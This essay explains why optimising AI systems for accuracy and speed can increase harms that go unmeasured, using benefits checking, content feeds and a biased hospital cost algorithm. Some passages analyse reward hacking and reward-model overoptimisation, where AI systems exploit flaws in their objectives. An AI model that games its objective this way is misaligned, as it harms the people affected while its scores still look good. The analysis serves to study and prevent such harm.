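# How optimising AI for accuracy and speed can increase harms that are not measured

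## What accuracy and speed measure, and what they leave out

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems help read medical scans, rank job applicants, recommend videos and pick tax returns for audit. The people who build and buy these systems compare them mainly on two metrics, accuracy and speed. Accuracy is how closely a system's outputs match the recorded answers it is scored against.

Critics have long argued that judging a system by numbers can miss some of the damage it does to people or to society, because that damage appears in none of the metrics its makers and owners use. They argue that improving the metrics can also increase this unmeasured harm, and that nobody who looks only at the metrics will notice.

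### How a system is scored

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a tool that ranks benefit claims for checking. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026), an AI model picks out claims for Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes, and staff make all the decisions. The figures that follow are for a hypothetical tool of this kind, not the department's model.

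Suppose the developers have 1,000 old claims that officers have investigated. The officers found that 100 were wrong, meaning that the claimant was getting too much, and 900 were right. The claims and these recorded answers form a test set, which the developers keep separate from the data the model learned from. The tool gives each claim a probability of being wrong and flags the 100 claims with the highest probabilities. Of those, 60 are wrong and 40 are right, so the tool misses the other 40 wrong claims.

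The tool has therefore classified 60 wrong claims and 860 right ones correctly, an accuracy of 92%. A tool that flagged no claims would still score 90%. Datasets in which one category far outnumbers the other are common, and *A critical analysis of metrics used for measuring progress in artificial intelligence* (2020) cites evidence that different metrics hardly correlate with one another on such datasets.

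Developers often also report the AUC, the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random case with the outcome than to a random case without it. If the tool scores the wrong claim higher in 88% of pairs made up of one wrong claim and one right claim, its AUC is 0.88. Random scoring would give 0.5. The AUC depends only on how the tool ranks claims, so it stays the same however many claims the department decides to check. Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated tool gives 50 claims a 30% chance of being wrong, about 15 of them should be wrong. A tool can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, halving every probability from a well-calibrated tool would make it badly calibrated but leave its AUC unchanged.

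Speed is also measured by two numbers, the time per answer and the throughput, which is the number of cases the tool handles in a given time. If the tool needs a tenth of a second per claim, one machine handles 36,000 claims an hour. Ten machines raise the throughput tenfold but don't change the time per answer.

The 40 people whom the tool flagged wrongly count as 40 errors in the accuracy figure, each with the same weight as a wrong claim that the tool missed. The figure is the same whether a check means that an official glances at a file or that the department stops payments and demands a year of bank statements. If one of the 40 falls behind on her rent, or gives up a benefit she is entitled to, no score changes. The metrics also don't show whether the 60 people flagged correctly committed fraud or misread a form, or whether the department recovers the money over five years or five months.

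In a similar case in 2025, Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), compared Child Benefit records with travel data to find claimants who had left the country. It used ordinary data matching, not AI. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) counts 23,794 enquiries in the first rollout and gives HMRC's estimate of £366 million in gross savings by 2029–30. HMRC confirmed 38% of the matches it investigated as ineligible, compared with 54% in the pilot. The National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud* reports that HMRC also suspended payments to over 8,000 eligible claimants without warning and had not considered the effect on them. A manager could tell from the 38% figure that the matching had got worse, but not how several weeks without the money affected a family.

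### The argument in premises

The argument about AI runs as follows.

1. Metrics, above all accuracy and speed, steer how people design, choose and buy AI systems.
2. Some harms appear in none of these metrics.
3. Changes that improve the metrics can increase some of those harms.

Therefore, people who steer by the metrics can increase harm without seeing it.

The first premise is true of design almost by definition. Thomas and Uminsky (2020) point out in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* that training a neural network means adjusting its parameters, θ, to make a single number as small as possible. This number, the objective or cost function J(θ), usually includes a measure of performance on the training data. *A critical analysis of metrics used for measuring progress in artificial intelligence* found that researchers comparing finished models most commonly report one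 metric per test.

There is less evidence on purchasing, though public bodies do tend to report the results of checking schemes in money. In October 2026 a member of parliament asked the Department for Work and Pensions how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, and with what results for different groups. The department replied that no AI model refers claims directly for fraud investigation, which answered the question as worded (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). It then described its performance on fraud by citing a commitment to save £14.6 billion by 2030–31 and a fraud rate of 2.2%, down from a peak of 3.0%.

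The second premise is hard to dispute after the Child Benefit case. Together, the first two premises support the weak claim that metrics miss harm, so a good score does not show that a system is harmless. Many policy proposals need only this claim. For example, *The AI Regulation Fight Is About Speed. It Should Be About Measurement* (Esmer and Ozel, 2026) calls for a standardised and independently verified system to track AI's harms, and the weak claim is reason enough to want one.

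The strong claim, that better scores cause more harm, needs the third premise, which does not follow from the other two. A harm that nobody records may shrink as accuracy rises, or it may stay the same. If HMRC's matching had kept the pilot's hit rate, fewer eligible families would probably have lost their payments, whether or not anyone was counting them. So the case supports the weak claim and, if anything, is evidence against the strong one.

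The strong claim requires a mechanism that ties the improvement to the damage. A theorem establishes such a link for objectives that omit something people value, but an office water cooler provides a simpler example. In *Rethinking Optimization*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2025) imagine a company that cuts waiting times at the cooler by giving each employee a time slot. The queue disappears, along with the conversations people had in it, and collaboration suffers. The time slots cause both the shorter waits and the damage. Nokhiz and colleagues treat such effects as externalities, the economists' word for costs or benefits that fall on third parties, and propose adding each one to the objective with a weight. This can work only after someone has noticed the externality and found a way to quantify it.

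Harm can come from wrong outputs or from correct ones. Greater accuracy reduces the number of wrong outputs if the number of cases stays the same, so harm from correct outputs is more likely to support the strong claim. For example, a better tool finds more of the overpaid claimants. If the department recovers debts so quickly that some of them cannot buy food, additional correct flags add to the harm. The fault may lie with the recovery policy rather than the tool, but the tool's score has still gone up while the claimants' situation got worse, which is all that the strong claim says.

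### Why a harm escapes measurement

Harms are left out partly because other things are easier to measure. Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, observes that what is easy to measure is rarely what is important, and that people often choose a metric because the data already exist. Some harms also go unrecorded because developers do not test for them or do not publish what they find. Others would be hard to measure even for a well-intentioned, well-funded developer.

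Some harms appear late. The American bank Wells Fargo used cross-selling, the sale of further products to existing customers, as a proxy (a measurable substitute) for its goal of long-term customer relationships. According to Thomas and Uminsky, employees under intense pressure to sell opened 3.5 million fraudulent accounts. New accounts raised the sales figures immediately, but the loss of the customer trust that the bank had set out to build takes much longer to show.

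Other harms are spread so thinly that no single instance looks harmful. In one week of April 2019, Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube engineer, collected 84,695 videos and counted how many channels led YouTube's algorithm to recommend each one. A video from the Russian state broadcaster RT was an extreme outlier, although only about 55,000 people had watched it. Chaslot worried that Russian points of view could be gradually and subtly elevated. His data cannot show whether viewers' opinions changed, and a tiny shift in each of many viewers would be very hard to detect in any one of them.

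Measures of performance can also miss people who are affected by a system but never use it. The user of a claims-ranking tool is the department, so a survey of user satisfaction would leave out the claimants. In the English health service of the 2000s, for example, some hospitals cancelled scheduled operations to free up staff to meet targets for emergency department waiting times. The patients whose operations were cancelled were not in the emergency department, so its waiting times could improve without reflecting the harm to them.

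A fourth group of harms depends on what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a claimant stops claiming soon after getting a review letter. She may have found a job, or she may have been entitled to the money but unable to face the paperwork. The department's records look the same in both cases, and a careless analyst could count both as savings. To tell them apart, someone has to compare claimants who got the letter with similar claimants who did not, and a test set of old claims doesn't include that comparison.

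Some harms are hard to define. IBTimes UK reports concerns about stress and bias in the Universal Credit trial. Stress has no agreed unit, and bias can be measured in several ways because fairness has several mathematical definitions. A developer might report all of these measures, but *Measuring the right thing* (2025) argues that somebody still has to say which of them matter in a given case, and why. That is a conceptual question, separate from whether the numbers are reliable.

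### From Ridgway to machine learning

These problems predate AI. The accounting professor James Martin summarises cases from V. F. Ridgway's 1956 paper on the side effects of performance measures. One employment office judged its interviewers by the number of interviews they held, so they rushed the interviews, and very few applicants found work. Investigators with a quota of eight cases a month picked easy cases near the end of the month and left urgent ones waiting. Factory managers chasing production records neglected repairs. Each of these workplaces measured throughput, the metric on which software now does best. According to Psych Safety's *Dysfunctional Consequences of Performance Measurements*, Ridgway also argued that staff are likely to treat even a measure introduced purely for information as a definition of what matters in their job.

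Campbell's law, which the psychologist Donald Campbell formulated in the 1970s, holds that the more a society relies on a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt the indicator, and the more it will distort the process it was supposed to monitor.

Goodhart's law comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks targeted whichever measure of the money supply had the most stable relationship with incomes, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, most extremely for the measures the banks had chosen. The British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. In an encyclopedia entry reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls the remark a "throwaway line" based on limited observation. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later supplied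 the popular version, that a measure stops being useful once people treat it as a target.

Goodhart's law and Campbell's law support different conclusions, though people often cite them interchangeably. Goodhart's law implies that a high score becomes less informative once people aim at it, which is the weak claim. Campbell's law adds that pursuing the score damages the activity itself, as happened with Ridgway's interviewers. Campbell's law and Ridgway's example therefore support the strong claim better than Goodhart's law does.

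Laws about officials and employees may also apply to software, even though it has no career to protect. Thomas and Uminsky argue that in deep learning the measure is the target by definition, since training consists of optimising it, and that AI is unusually efficient at doing so. Manheim adds that part of the problem requires no cheating. Height and skill at basketball are correlated, but among the tallest people the best few players are unlikely to be the tallest few. Training is a very strong form of selection, and anyone who selects strongly on an imperfect proxy will end up with cases where the proxy no longer tracks the goal.

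The evidence in Thomas and Uminsky is a set of case studies chosen because they went wrong, so we cannot use them to estimate how often optimisation does harm. Several, including Wells Fargo and the English hospitals, involve no AI. The essay-grading software used in at least 22 American states is a more relevant case. It scores features such as sentence length, vocabulary and spelling, and it gives good marks to computer-generated gibberish full of sophisticated words. This is clear evidence that a score can diverge from the quality of an essay, but weaker evidence of harm to pupils.

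Thomas and Uminsky recommend using several metrics instead of one, along with qualitative accounts and the involvement of the people affected. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments* (2022), however, argues that even one appropriate metric is hard to choose, and that several may conflict. Ridgway had similarly complained that, with many measures, each employee has to guess whether a gain on one is worth a loss on another.

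### Errors and delays are harms too

Improving an AI system's accuracy and speed often reduces harm, including harm that nobody measures. A wrong answer from a benefits tool can cost a family its income, and a slow answer can leave the same family waiting for money it is owed. Accuracy and speed are proxies for things that people have good reason to want. Optimising for them therefore increases unmeasured harm only under some conditions, which still need to be specified.

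The number of needless checks depends on how often the department runs the hypothetical tool, as well as on the tool's accuracy. Suppose a new version flags 75 wrong claims and 25 right ones, so that accuracy rises from 92% to 95%. If the department still checks 100 claims a year, the number of people it checks needlessly falls from 40 to 25. But if the new version is so fast and cheap that the department runs it every month, checking 100 claims each time, and the mix of claims stays the same, there will be 300 needless checks a year.

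## Why optimising an incomplete objective can make things worse

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) presents a mathematical model of an AI system whose objective omits some of the things its designers value, and identifies conditions under which optimising that objective leaves people worse off than before the system started. In this model, the loss comes from competition for resources, because the system takes resources from what the objective omits to increase what the objective includes.

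### The model and its first theorem

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a state of the world, s, by L numbers, each giving the level of one attribute that people value. Each attribute has a minimum level. A function U gives the overall value of a state to people, and it rises whenever any attribute rises. Resources are finite, so the attributes cannot all be high at once. A cost function C, which also rises with every attribute, expresses this limit, and only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible.

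The designers cannot write down everything they value, so they give the system an objective that depends on only J of the L attributes. The system then changes the world bit by bit and, in the long run, raises the objective as high as the resources allow. The model contains no other assumption about how the system behaves.

According to Theorem 1, if this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its floor. Suppose instead that the system has settled with some omitted attribute still above its floor. Lowering that attribute slightly would free resources without changing the objective, which does not depend on it. Using those resources to increase a measured attribute would then raise the objective, so the system could not have settled.

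This happens no matter how much people care about the omitted attribute. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that it may still be harmless, because people lose little when a trivial attribute disappears. Whether people are worse off overall depends on how much they gain in exchange.

### A content feed in numbers

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the exchange with a system that recommends content. People value four attributes of the feed, which are advertising revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), the diversity of content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). The feed's total value is A + B + C + D. Users' attention and screen space are finite, so the squares of the four levels can add up to at most 100. Because of the squares, each further unit of an attribute uses more resources than the last. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, and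 the designers choose to optimise only A and B.

The units are arbitrary and the starting levels are illustrative. Suppose the feed starts by showing posts in date order, with plenty of diversity and well-being but little revenue. A and B start at 3, C and D start at 6.40, and all the floors are zero. The system then raises A and B together, taking the resources equally from C and D.

| A and B, each | C and D, each | Measured part (A + B) | Value (A + B + C + D) |
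|---|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 6.40 | 6.0 | 18.8 |
| 5.00 | 5.00 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 6.40 | 3.00 | 12.8 | 18.8 |
| 7.00 | 1.00 | 14.0 | 16.0 |
| 7.07 | 0.00 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the system gains 4 points of revenue and engagement and loses 2.8 points of diversity and well-being, which raises value from 18.8 to 20, the highest level possible. Every trade after that lowers value, and the whole improvement is gone by the time the measured part reaches 12.8. The final step adds 0.14 points to the measured part and removes 2 points of diversity and well-being.

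A team that checked on users early would find them better off and would be right to call the objective a success. Later, users become worse off, but the team could not detect this from the score alone because it rises throughout, from 6 to 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that value to users eventually falls below its starting level whichever two of the four attributes the designers pick.

### How large the losses can become

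In the feed, the floors at zero keep value from falling below 14.1. Theorem 2 concerns worlds with lower floors and depends on a condition called compactness. Under this condition, if you keep changing the world in one direction, increasing some attributes and reducing others, you must eventually run out of resources or push value below any given level.

Losses from an incomplete objective can become arbitrarily large if and only if this condition holds. When it does, full optimisation will push value down to any given level, however low, or below it, provided the minimum of any one omitted attribute is low enough.

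In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth (2026) re-examines when maximising a proxy is harmful, using a smaller example that also shows how Theorem 2 works. People value happiness (x) and beauty (y) equally, so total value is x + y. Resources require that 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, and the objective contains only happiness. If the floor for beauty is 0, the system ends with happiness at 4.25 and a total value of 4.25. With a floor of −10, happiness ends at 4.32 and total value at −5.7, so losing ten points of beauty raises happiness by only 0.07. With a floor of −100, total value ends at about −96, because happiness cannot rise above 4.33 however far beauty falls.

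Diminishing returns make compactness plausible. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that it holds if value and resource use each add up across attributes, if each extra unit of resources spent on an attribute adds less value as that attribute grows, eventually almost none, and if the resources needed to raise an attribute by one unit never fall close to zero. Compactness can fail when returns are constant. In another of Neth's examples, the limit is x + y ≤ 5, value is x + 2y, and the objective contains only y. Each unit moved from x to y adds a unit of value, so optimising the incomplete objective also gives people the most value.

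Neth argues that compactness is the wrong condition. It is too weak because it does not guarantee harm unless the floors are low. In the happiness example with a floor of zero, people who start with 2 of each improve slightly, from a value of 4 to 4.25, whereas people who start with 3 of each fall from 6 to 4.25. Compactness is also too strong because it rules out any view on which there is a limit to how bad things can get, although optimisation can do damage in a world with such a limit.

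Neth's replacement, Actual Balance, is easier to apply. It requires that at least one omitted attribute is above its floor today, and that every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today's. By Theorem 1, complete optimisation must then leave people worse off than they started. The feed meets this condition because its best possible value with no diversity is 17.3, below the initial 18.8. A badly run feed that starts with all four attributes at 3 does not meet it. Its value rises from 12 to 14.1, so people gain even though diversity and well-being disappear.

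Actual Balance suggests asking whether a real system affects anything unmeasured that is so important that no improvement in the score could make up for losing it completely. For people on Universal Credit, having enough money for food is plausibly one such thing. But Neth's results, like Theorems 1 and 2, concern the long run. They don't show how soon the losses begin, or whether a particular system is still at the stage where improving the score does more good than harm.

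### Paying for the measurable part of a job

Economists had found a similar problem with human workers thirty years earlier. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied employers who can measure only some of what they want from a worker. They discussed a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking, and spoken and written communication.

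Pay affects how people divide their effort as well as how much effort they make. If all tasks draw on the same pool of time and attention, a reward for one gives the worker a reason to take time away from the others. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's starkest example, a homeowner hires a builder. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. Suppose the builder is willing to do a fair amount of work for a fixed fee, and the job is worthless if the qualities the owner can't measure get no attention. Then even a small bonus for punctuality leads the builder to put all their effort into finishing on time, so the owner does best to offer no bonus.

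Few real builders would react so sharply. The model's result is extreme because its builder does not care how to divide the time until a bonus favours one task. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude more generally that the harder the competing tasks are to measure, the weaker the reward for the measurable one should be. Where an employer can split the work, they recommend giving the easily measured tasks to one person, with strong incentives, and the remaining tasks to another.

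As evidence, they cite Anderson and Schmittlein's research on electronics companies, which found that the difficulty of measuring individual sales best predicted whether a company employed its own sales staff or used independent agents. This fits the theory, since employees usually work under weaker incentives than independent agents, but it does not show that strong incentives had harmed the unmeasured work.

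Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the result to AI. They consider a system that divides a fixed amount of computation among several qualities of its output. The system allocates computation to a quality that the evaluation covers both because the evaluation rewards it and because the system has partly absorbed its designers' priorities. Only the second reason applies to a quality that the evaluation does not cover. Wang and Huang prove that uncovered qualities never get more computation than under the best division, and that overall value falls short of the best possible.

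The claim that better scores cause more harm is stronger than the claim that results fall short of the best possible. Wang and Huang's model supports the stronger claim when scores improve because the covered qualities are rewarded more strongly, but not when they improve simply because there is more computing power. With the budget unchanged, a stronger reward for the covered qualities takes computation away from the rest. A larger budget increases the computation spent on every quality that already gets some, including the uncovered ones.

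### Objectives that include everything

Neth also objects that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider only objectives that omit attributes entirely. An objective can also go wrong if it covers everything people value but gives the attributes the wrong weights, or if it tracks something merely correlated with what they want. Adding more metrics would not necessarily fix these errors.

In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) studied objectives that rise with every attribute people value but trade the attributes off at different rates from those people would choose. The frontier is the set of states in which nobody can raise one attribute without lowering another. Cross and colleagues prove that, when the attributes have limited ranges, optimising an objective of this kind can reduce value to a given level if and only if some state on the frontier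 is that bad.

In the paper's example, an AI agent buys ingredients and prepares meals for a restaurant. It has accurate data on the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, and its objective rises with both. The best combinations it can achieve range from a few excellent meals to many poor ones. For each combination, including the one with no customer satisfaction, there is some such objective that would lead the agent to choose it.

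If the feed's designers include all four attributes but count A and B double, full optimisation ends with a value of 19.0, slightly above the start. Counting them triple gives 17.9, which is below the start but far better than the 14.1 that results from leaving C and D out. In this example, including the neglected attributes helps even at the wrong weights, but it doesn't guarantee that people end up better off than at the start.

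Cross and colleagues also examined objectives that match people's ratings of most states of the world. A railway junction with two trains and two switches has four possible settings. People rate three of them 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and rate the fourth, which makes the trains collide, 0. Suppose an objective matches the first three ratings exactly but gives the collision 1.0. It is correct about three quarters of the states, yet a system that maximises it will cause the crash. The number of settings grows exponentially with the number of switches, so an objective could match people's ratings in almost every setting and still give a collision the highest score.

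This problem applies to accuracy scores in general, because accuracy is an average over the cases in a test and a rare mistake barely affects it. An optimiser moves towards whatever scores highest on the objective rather than sampling cases at random, so if the rare mistake is a large overestimate, the optimiser will move towards it.

These findings show that optimising an incomplete objective can make things worse, but not how often it does. Cross and colleagues say they have shown only that catastrophic objectives exist, and that estimating their likelihood would require assumptions about which objectives training tends to produce. One of their proofs adds a narrow spike of approval at the worst state of the world, which they admit is an unnatural feature for an objective. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) notes that the many recorded cases of AI agents exploiting flaws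 in their objectives have typically been benign.

The evidence is better for objectives that are simply noisy. Developers of language models often train a reward model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, then optimise the language model against those predictions. In 2023 Gao and colleagues found that the quality of the answers rose at first as the language model moved away from its starting point, then stalled or declined. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how the number of comparisons used to train the reward model affects this peak. They used a large reward model in place of people's true preferences and trained much smaller ones on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. For each prompt, they then picked the answer that a small model rated highest from up to 8,192 candidates.

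The best achievable quality grew roughly in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. That square root rises by only about 40% when the number of comparisons grows 500-fold, so more data lets developers optimise only slightly further before the gains run out. The experiment supports the pattern of real early gains followed by illusory ones in working language models. It does not test the theory of omitted attributes, because the small models failed through error rather than omission, and the true preferences were themselves the output of a model.

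### When measured and omitted goods rise together

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems assume that lowering an omitted attribute always frees resources for a measured one, but often it does not. In HMRC's Child Benefit checks, for example, a better hit rate would have spared more eligible families, so improving the measured attribute would also have improved the unmeasured one.

Holmstrom and Milgrom reach the same conclusion about teachers. The case for rewarding test scores is stronger if teaching basic skills also makes it easier to teach higher-order thinking. In Wang and Huang's model, uncovered qualities can also improve when covered ones do, as when more careful reasoning makes an answer both more accurate and more coherent. They add that uncovered qualities are still somewhat neglected unless the link is perfect. Neth warns that optimising a measure may also break such links, as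 Goodhart's law describes. For example, publication counts may correlate with good research until a department starts to maximise them and its staff submit several versions of the same paper.

Some flaws in an objective do no harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that an objective that overrates every possible output by the same amount still ranks them correctly, so picking the highest-rated output remains the right choice. The same paper cites work by Khalaf and colleagues in which optimising an imperfect proxy could produce steady improvement, immediate decline, or a decline followed by a recovery, depending on the conditions. To show that optimising an objective does harm, one must therefore show both that it is incomplete and that the missing part competes with the measured part.

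Competition between measured and unmeasured goals is fairly easy to identify in a content feed, because the ranking decides what people see and every slot given to one post is lost to another. It is less obvious for a model that learns to predict old benefit decisions, because raising its accuracy on a fixed set of records takes nothing from claimants. There, the competition comes from decisions people make about the model, for example if the department spends its money on a more accurate tool instead of on staff who answer the phone.

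### Three remedies and what they require

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study three ways to prevent the losses. The simplest is to hold the omitted attributes fixed. If diversity and well-being cannot change, and the objective weighs the other attributes as people do, any gain in the objective is a gain in value. In the feed, however, holding C and D at 6.40 would leave too few resources to raise A + B above its starting value of 6. Users would avoid the eventual loss but also miss the early improvement from 18.8 to 20. The designers would also have to protect a long list of attributes, including some they may never have thought of.

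Another remedy is to revise the objective at regular intervals. People check the state of the world, then keep the objective, replace it or switch the system off. Regular revision alone guarantees nothing, because a system could wreck an omitted attribute for a tiny gain before the first review. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore also assume that the system is efficient, meaning that it lowers omitted attributes only as much as it must to raise measured ones.

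If the system is efficient, the designers should put into the objective the attributes for which a unit of resources currently adds the most value. In the feed, these are always the scarcest attributes. At the start, revenue and engagement are the scarcest, so the designers chose correctly. When all four attributes reach 5, no further trade is worth making, and beyond that point diversity and well-being are scarcer. The designers' mistake was to keep optimising for revenue and engagement past that point.

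The third remedy is to limit the system's speed, because revision works only if the system is slow enough. An objective is reliable only near the state the designers chose it for, so the system must not move far from that state between reviews. Suppose the feed adds one point a week to A + B and the designers review it every four weeks. At the first review they find it at its best, with a value of 20, and can stop. If a new version makes the same changes four times as fast, it passes the best state after one week and has eliminated diversity and well-being soon after the second, about two weeks before the review. To keep the same protection, a team that doubles a system's speed has to halve the time between reviews.

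Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that a combination of these methods can reach the best possible state. At each review, the designers choose the attributes where resources add the most and the least value, let the system trade between them, and hold everything else fixed. Neth replies that this assumes away the original difficulty, because the designers would have to be able to measure every attribute and know how much each contributes to value. If they could do that, they would have little need for a proxy.

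Neth suggests a more modest rule, which is to optimise the best available proxy, watch whether things are getting better or worse overall, and stop if they are getting worse. People need to know only the direction of change, but even that can be difficult, because harm may take a long time to appear and other events also affect the outcome. If rent arrears rose among claimants after a benefits department introduced a new tool, officials would still have to work out whether the cause was the tool or higher rents. An organisation may also have legal or institutional reasons to carry on.

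## Accurate prediction of the wrong quantity

An AI system can do harm by predicting the wrong quantity, even if it takes no resources from anything people value. A hospital may want to find the patients who most need extra care, but its database records how much each patient cost, not how much care each one needs. If developers train a model to predict costs and the hospital treats the predictions as estimates of need, the hospital will misjudge every patient whose costs don't reflect their need, however accurate the model is.

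### How a record takes the place of the goal

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) describes the usual procedure. Developers collect past cases, each with known characteristics, X, and a recorded outcome, Y, called the target variable or label. A model learns from these cases to make a prediction, Ŷ, for people whose outcomes are still unknown. The organisation then acts on the prediction, most simply by approving everyone whose Ŷ is above a threshold. For a perfect model, Ŷ would equal Y for everyone.

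Even then, Ŷ might not equal what the organisation wants to know. Call that N, for need, and suppose all three quantities are on the same scale. Then

Ŷ − N = (Ŷ − Y) + (Y − N).

The first bracket is the prediction error, which accuracy metrics measure and training reduces. The second is the gap between the label and the goal. Accuracy metrics do not measure this gap, and better training on the same label does not change it.

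Reducing prediction error can make decisions worse. Suppose, for example, that patients in groups A and B are equally ill, but each chronic condition costs $1,000 a year to treat in group A and only $800 in group B, perhaps because group B lives further from the clinic and goes less often. The hospital offers extra care to anyone with a predicted cost of at least $4,000. A crude model assumes $900 per condition for everyone, while an exact model predicts every patient's cost correctly.

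| Patient | Crude model | Exact model |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, four conditions | $3,600, no extra care | $4,000, extra care |
| Group B, four conditions | $3,600, no extra care | $3,200, no extra care |
| Group A, five conditions | $4,500, extra care | $5,000, extra care |
| Group B, five conditions | $4,500, extra care | $4,000, extra care |

The crude model treats equally ill patients equally, even though its cost prediction is wrong for every patient. The exact model predicts every cost correctly, but it admits patients from group A with four conditions and requires five for patients from group B.

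If the hospital has room for everyone who meets the threshold, nobody in group B loses a place. But suppose it has 100 places and 50 patients of each of the four kinds. With the crude model, all the places go to the 100 patients with five conditions. With the exact model, 50 places go to the group A patients with five conditions, and the other 100 patients who meet the threshold are tied at $4,000. If the hospital draws lots for the remaining 50 places, about 25 patients from group B will lose their places to patients from group A who are less ill.

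The crude model was fair only because its errors happened to cancel the gap between cost and need. Random errors, unrelated to group, would not have cancelled it, and correcting them would have helped sicker patients in both groups. More accuracy on the wrong label is most dangerous when the model gains it by getting better at telling groups apart. This can happen even if nobody records the group, for example when developers add data on postcodes or past clinic visits.

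### Costs and illness in American hospitals

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found this problem in a commercial system that affected millions of patients. American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. These programmes are expensive, so health systems use risk scores to choose the patients. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year.

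The algorithm in the study predicted each patient's total medical costs from the previous year's insurance claims, without using race. At the hospital that supplied the data, patients who scored above the 97th percentile were automatically marked for the programme. For those above the 55th percentile, the system prompted their doctors to consider enrolling them.

Obermeyer and colleagues had the algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015, linked to their diagnoses, laboratory tests and costs. Outsiders rarely get such data on a commercial algorithm. Black and White patients with the same score had roughly equal costs. At the median score, costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. The algorithm was therefore well calibrated for cost in both groups.

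Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia. Obermeyer and colleagues estimate from earlier research that the difference in blood sugar corresponds to a 30% difference in mortality.

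The explanation is that the label measures cost. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients. All the patients had insurance, but the researchers suggest that poverty can make it harder to get to appointments, and that mistrust and discrimination also reduce the care Black patients receive. Under these conditions, they write, "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health".

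The usual way of comparing such tools would not have revealed this. The Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used algorithms, including this one, by how accurately they predicted costs. A hospital that bought the top performer to find its sickest patients would have been choosing the best predictor of costs rather than of illness.

### What changing the label did

To test other labels, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way on the hospital's data. One predicted total costs, another avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. For each model, the table describes the highest-scoring 3% of patients whose data was not used to train it.

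| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on a measure close to its own label. The differences in predictive performance were modest, but the share of Black patients nearly doubled from the first model to the last. A developer who looked only at predictive performance might have thought the choice of label mattered little.

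Commentators often quote a larger increase in the share of Black patients selected for extra support, from 17.7% to 46.5%. This figure comes from a simulation in which the researchers kept the original scores but replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) attributes the increase to replacing cost with a closer measure of need, which was a different exercise.

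The simulation shows how large the disparity was, but not what a new label would achieve, because it used patients' actual health in the year in question, which a model can only predict. The label experiments are a better guide to what developers could do, and in those the figure rose from 14.1% to 26.7%.

Doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black. Among patients with similar scores, choosing at random would have given 18.3%, a difference that chance could easily produce, while choosing those with the most predicted chronic conditions would have given 26.9%.

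The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients in its national data. At the same scores, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. When the researchers and the manufacturer tried a new label that combined predictions of health and cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. They planned to include the improvements in a future version. These results describe which patients the algorithm would select, but do not show whether those patients became healthier.

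Opinions differ on whether cost was the wrong label. Baumann calls it a "flawed design choice", while Obermeyer and colleagues describe it as reasonable because the programmes exist partly to save money. But they also point out that the programmes do not reduce costs overall, and mainly prevent the sudden deteriorations that put people in hospital. Even if the only aim were to save money, it would therefore have been better to predict avoidable costs, which would also have selected more Black patients. All of these labels also assume that the patients with the greatest needs benefit most from the programme, which critics of predictive decision-making dispute.

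The study is strong evidence that an accurate model can do harm when its label is wrong, but weaker evidence that making such a model *more* accurate increases the harm, because it compares different labels rather than better and worse models of the same label. One hint that it might is that the cost model trained on the hospital's own data put fewer Black patients in its top group than the commercial algorithm did (14.1% against 17.7%). But the two figures come from different sets of patients, and the study does not report which model predicted costs better.

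### Engagement as a measure of what people want

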